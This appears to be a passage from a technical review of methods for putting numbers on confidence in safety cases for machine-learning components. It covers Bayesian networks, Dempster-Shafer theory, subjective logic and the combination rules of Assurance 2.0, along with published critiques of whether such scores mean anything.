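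*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* offers its cell-by-cell failure estimates as a source of prior knowledge about the learned part. Those estimates were lower than the ordinary test error on all three artificial datasets, so it is risky to base a strong belief on them. An assessor who uses them also needs fresh data for the n tests to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

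### Putting a number on a whole safety case

A safety case also contains claims that can't be tested by counting failures, such as that the labels are correct or that the hazard analysis is complete. Several methods combine experts' confidence in these claims into a single confidence figure for the whole argument.

In a Bayesian network, each claim or piece of evidence is a node, and a table gives its probability for each combination of states of the nodes it depends on. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which the procedure that judges test results may be wrong. A correct system passes the tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system is correct is 99.5%, but these figures imply that it was already about 98.5% before any testing. If the engineers first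 require a specification that is easy to test, an incorrect system passes only 13% of the time. The network is useful for finding this weak point, although Bloomfield and Rushby stress that they invented the probabilities.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an expert leave some belief uncommitted. An expert might assign 0.7 to "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.2 to "don't know". The belief in safety is then 0.7, and its plausibility, the most the evidence allows, is 0.9. If a second source gives the same figures, Dempster's rule of combination raises the belief to 0.90 and cuts "don't know" to 0.05. The rule assumes that the sources are independent, so this increase is unjustified if both rely on the same unrepresentative dataset.

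Subjective logic, a related approach, turns counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply it to a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With r successes and s failures, the belief is r / (r + s + 2) and the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which gives 0.956 and 0.0008. This uncertainty depends only on the number of cones, so they added more by hand to account for doubts about the dataset.

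The belief of 0.956 is also hard to interpret because it is practically the share of cones the detector found, not the probability that the detector is good enough. The calculation would give the same belief whether the requirement was 90%, which these data easily support, or 97%, which they contradict.

During operation, the method raises the confidence while the detector stays within its limits and lowers it immediately after a violation. Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian updating to get this quick response, so the result works better as a warning signal than as a probability. *CUBICS* (2026) stays closer to statistics. It combines Bayesian estimates with subjective logic to assess the failure probability separately in each situation.

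### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and look for "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be false). They calculate confidence only after doing both.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidences of all the subclaims, or add up the doubts. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the result falls as an argument grows, whatever its structure. Twenty subclaims at 99% each would give only about 80%. Their new rules depend on why the argument has several subclaims:

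| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reasons for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| Separate parts, such as different hazards | Average them, weighted by risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, weighted 60:30:10, give 90.5% |
| One reason adds nothing to the other | Take the higher | 95% and 90% give 95% |
| Steps that must all succeed | Multiply the confidences or add the doubts | 95% and 90% give 85.5% or 85% |

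The choice between the first and third rules can change the doubt tenfold. The doubt is 0.5% if testing and code analysis are independent, but 5% if they overlap completely. Assessors often can't tell which case applies, and Bloomfield and Rushby advise them to try both.

They also multiply the result by the confidence that the rule's conditions hold. If the assessor is 90% sure that the two reasons are independent, 99.5% becomes about 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which makes little sense because the test results would still support the claim even if the code analysis merely repeated them. A fairer calculation would use 95% for the case where independence fails, giving 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

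### Do these numbers mean anything?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 such techniques, and they followed it with a journal article in 2017. They found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Most proposals offered only an example with a plausible answer as evidence. When they varied these examples, they got implausible results for nine techniques. They had no worked example to vary for two of the other three.

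One common fault was that strong evidence elsewhere could mask missing or contrary evidence. Suppose an argument averages its confidence over 20 hazards, with 99% for 19 of them and 0% for the last, which has no evidence. The average is still 94%. Another was that the result depended on how analysts happened to divide up the hazards. If they grouped the 19 well-supported hazards into four, the average would fall to 79% on the same evidence.

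Only two of the proposals were assessed empirically. In one assessment, 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments. When they judged the same conclusion again, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a verbal scale. The technique's predictions differed from the students' answers by about as much, which is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters. The other assessment was a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the second technique would make assessments more accurate, but nobody measured whether it did.

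Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples don't apply to their method. In Assurance 2.0, a hazard without evidence makes the argument unsound, so the assessors reject the argument before calculating anything. This deals with missing evidence but not with weak evidence that the assessors have accepted. If their confidence for the last hazard were 50%, the equally weighted average would still be nearly 97%. Weighting by risk would expose the problem only if the assessors already knew that this hazard was serious.

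The reply also doesn't answer the main criticism, because it doesn't show that cases with higher scores turn out to be safer. Bloomfield and Rushby make the narrower claim that the numbers help assessors compare options and see where more evidence would be most useful. An assessor can use them this way without believing that a case rated 99% has a 1% chance of being wrong.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, argue for combining quantitative evidence with qualitative argument. They point out that confidence scores are themselves uncertain and subjective, and they use a scale with four levels of uncertainty to show where numbers stop being reliable. For a pedestrian detector, the levels might look like this:

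| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | Which pedestrians the car meets | Variance |
| 2 | Limited data | A miss rate measured on 10,000 images | Confidence interval |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence | Few images of night fog | Subjective probability or evidence theory |
| 4 | Limited understanding of how the system and its surroundings work | A hazard nobody has thought of | Mainly qualitative judgement |

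Elicitation and conservative Bayesian inference are most useful at the third level, where an expert knows something that the test data don't show. At the fourth level, an expert can give a probability but has no sound basis for it. Burton and Herd recommend that engineers state such gaps openly in the safety argument and keep revising it as new conditions appear in use.
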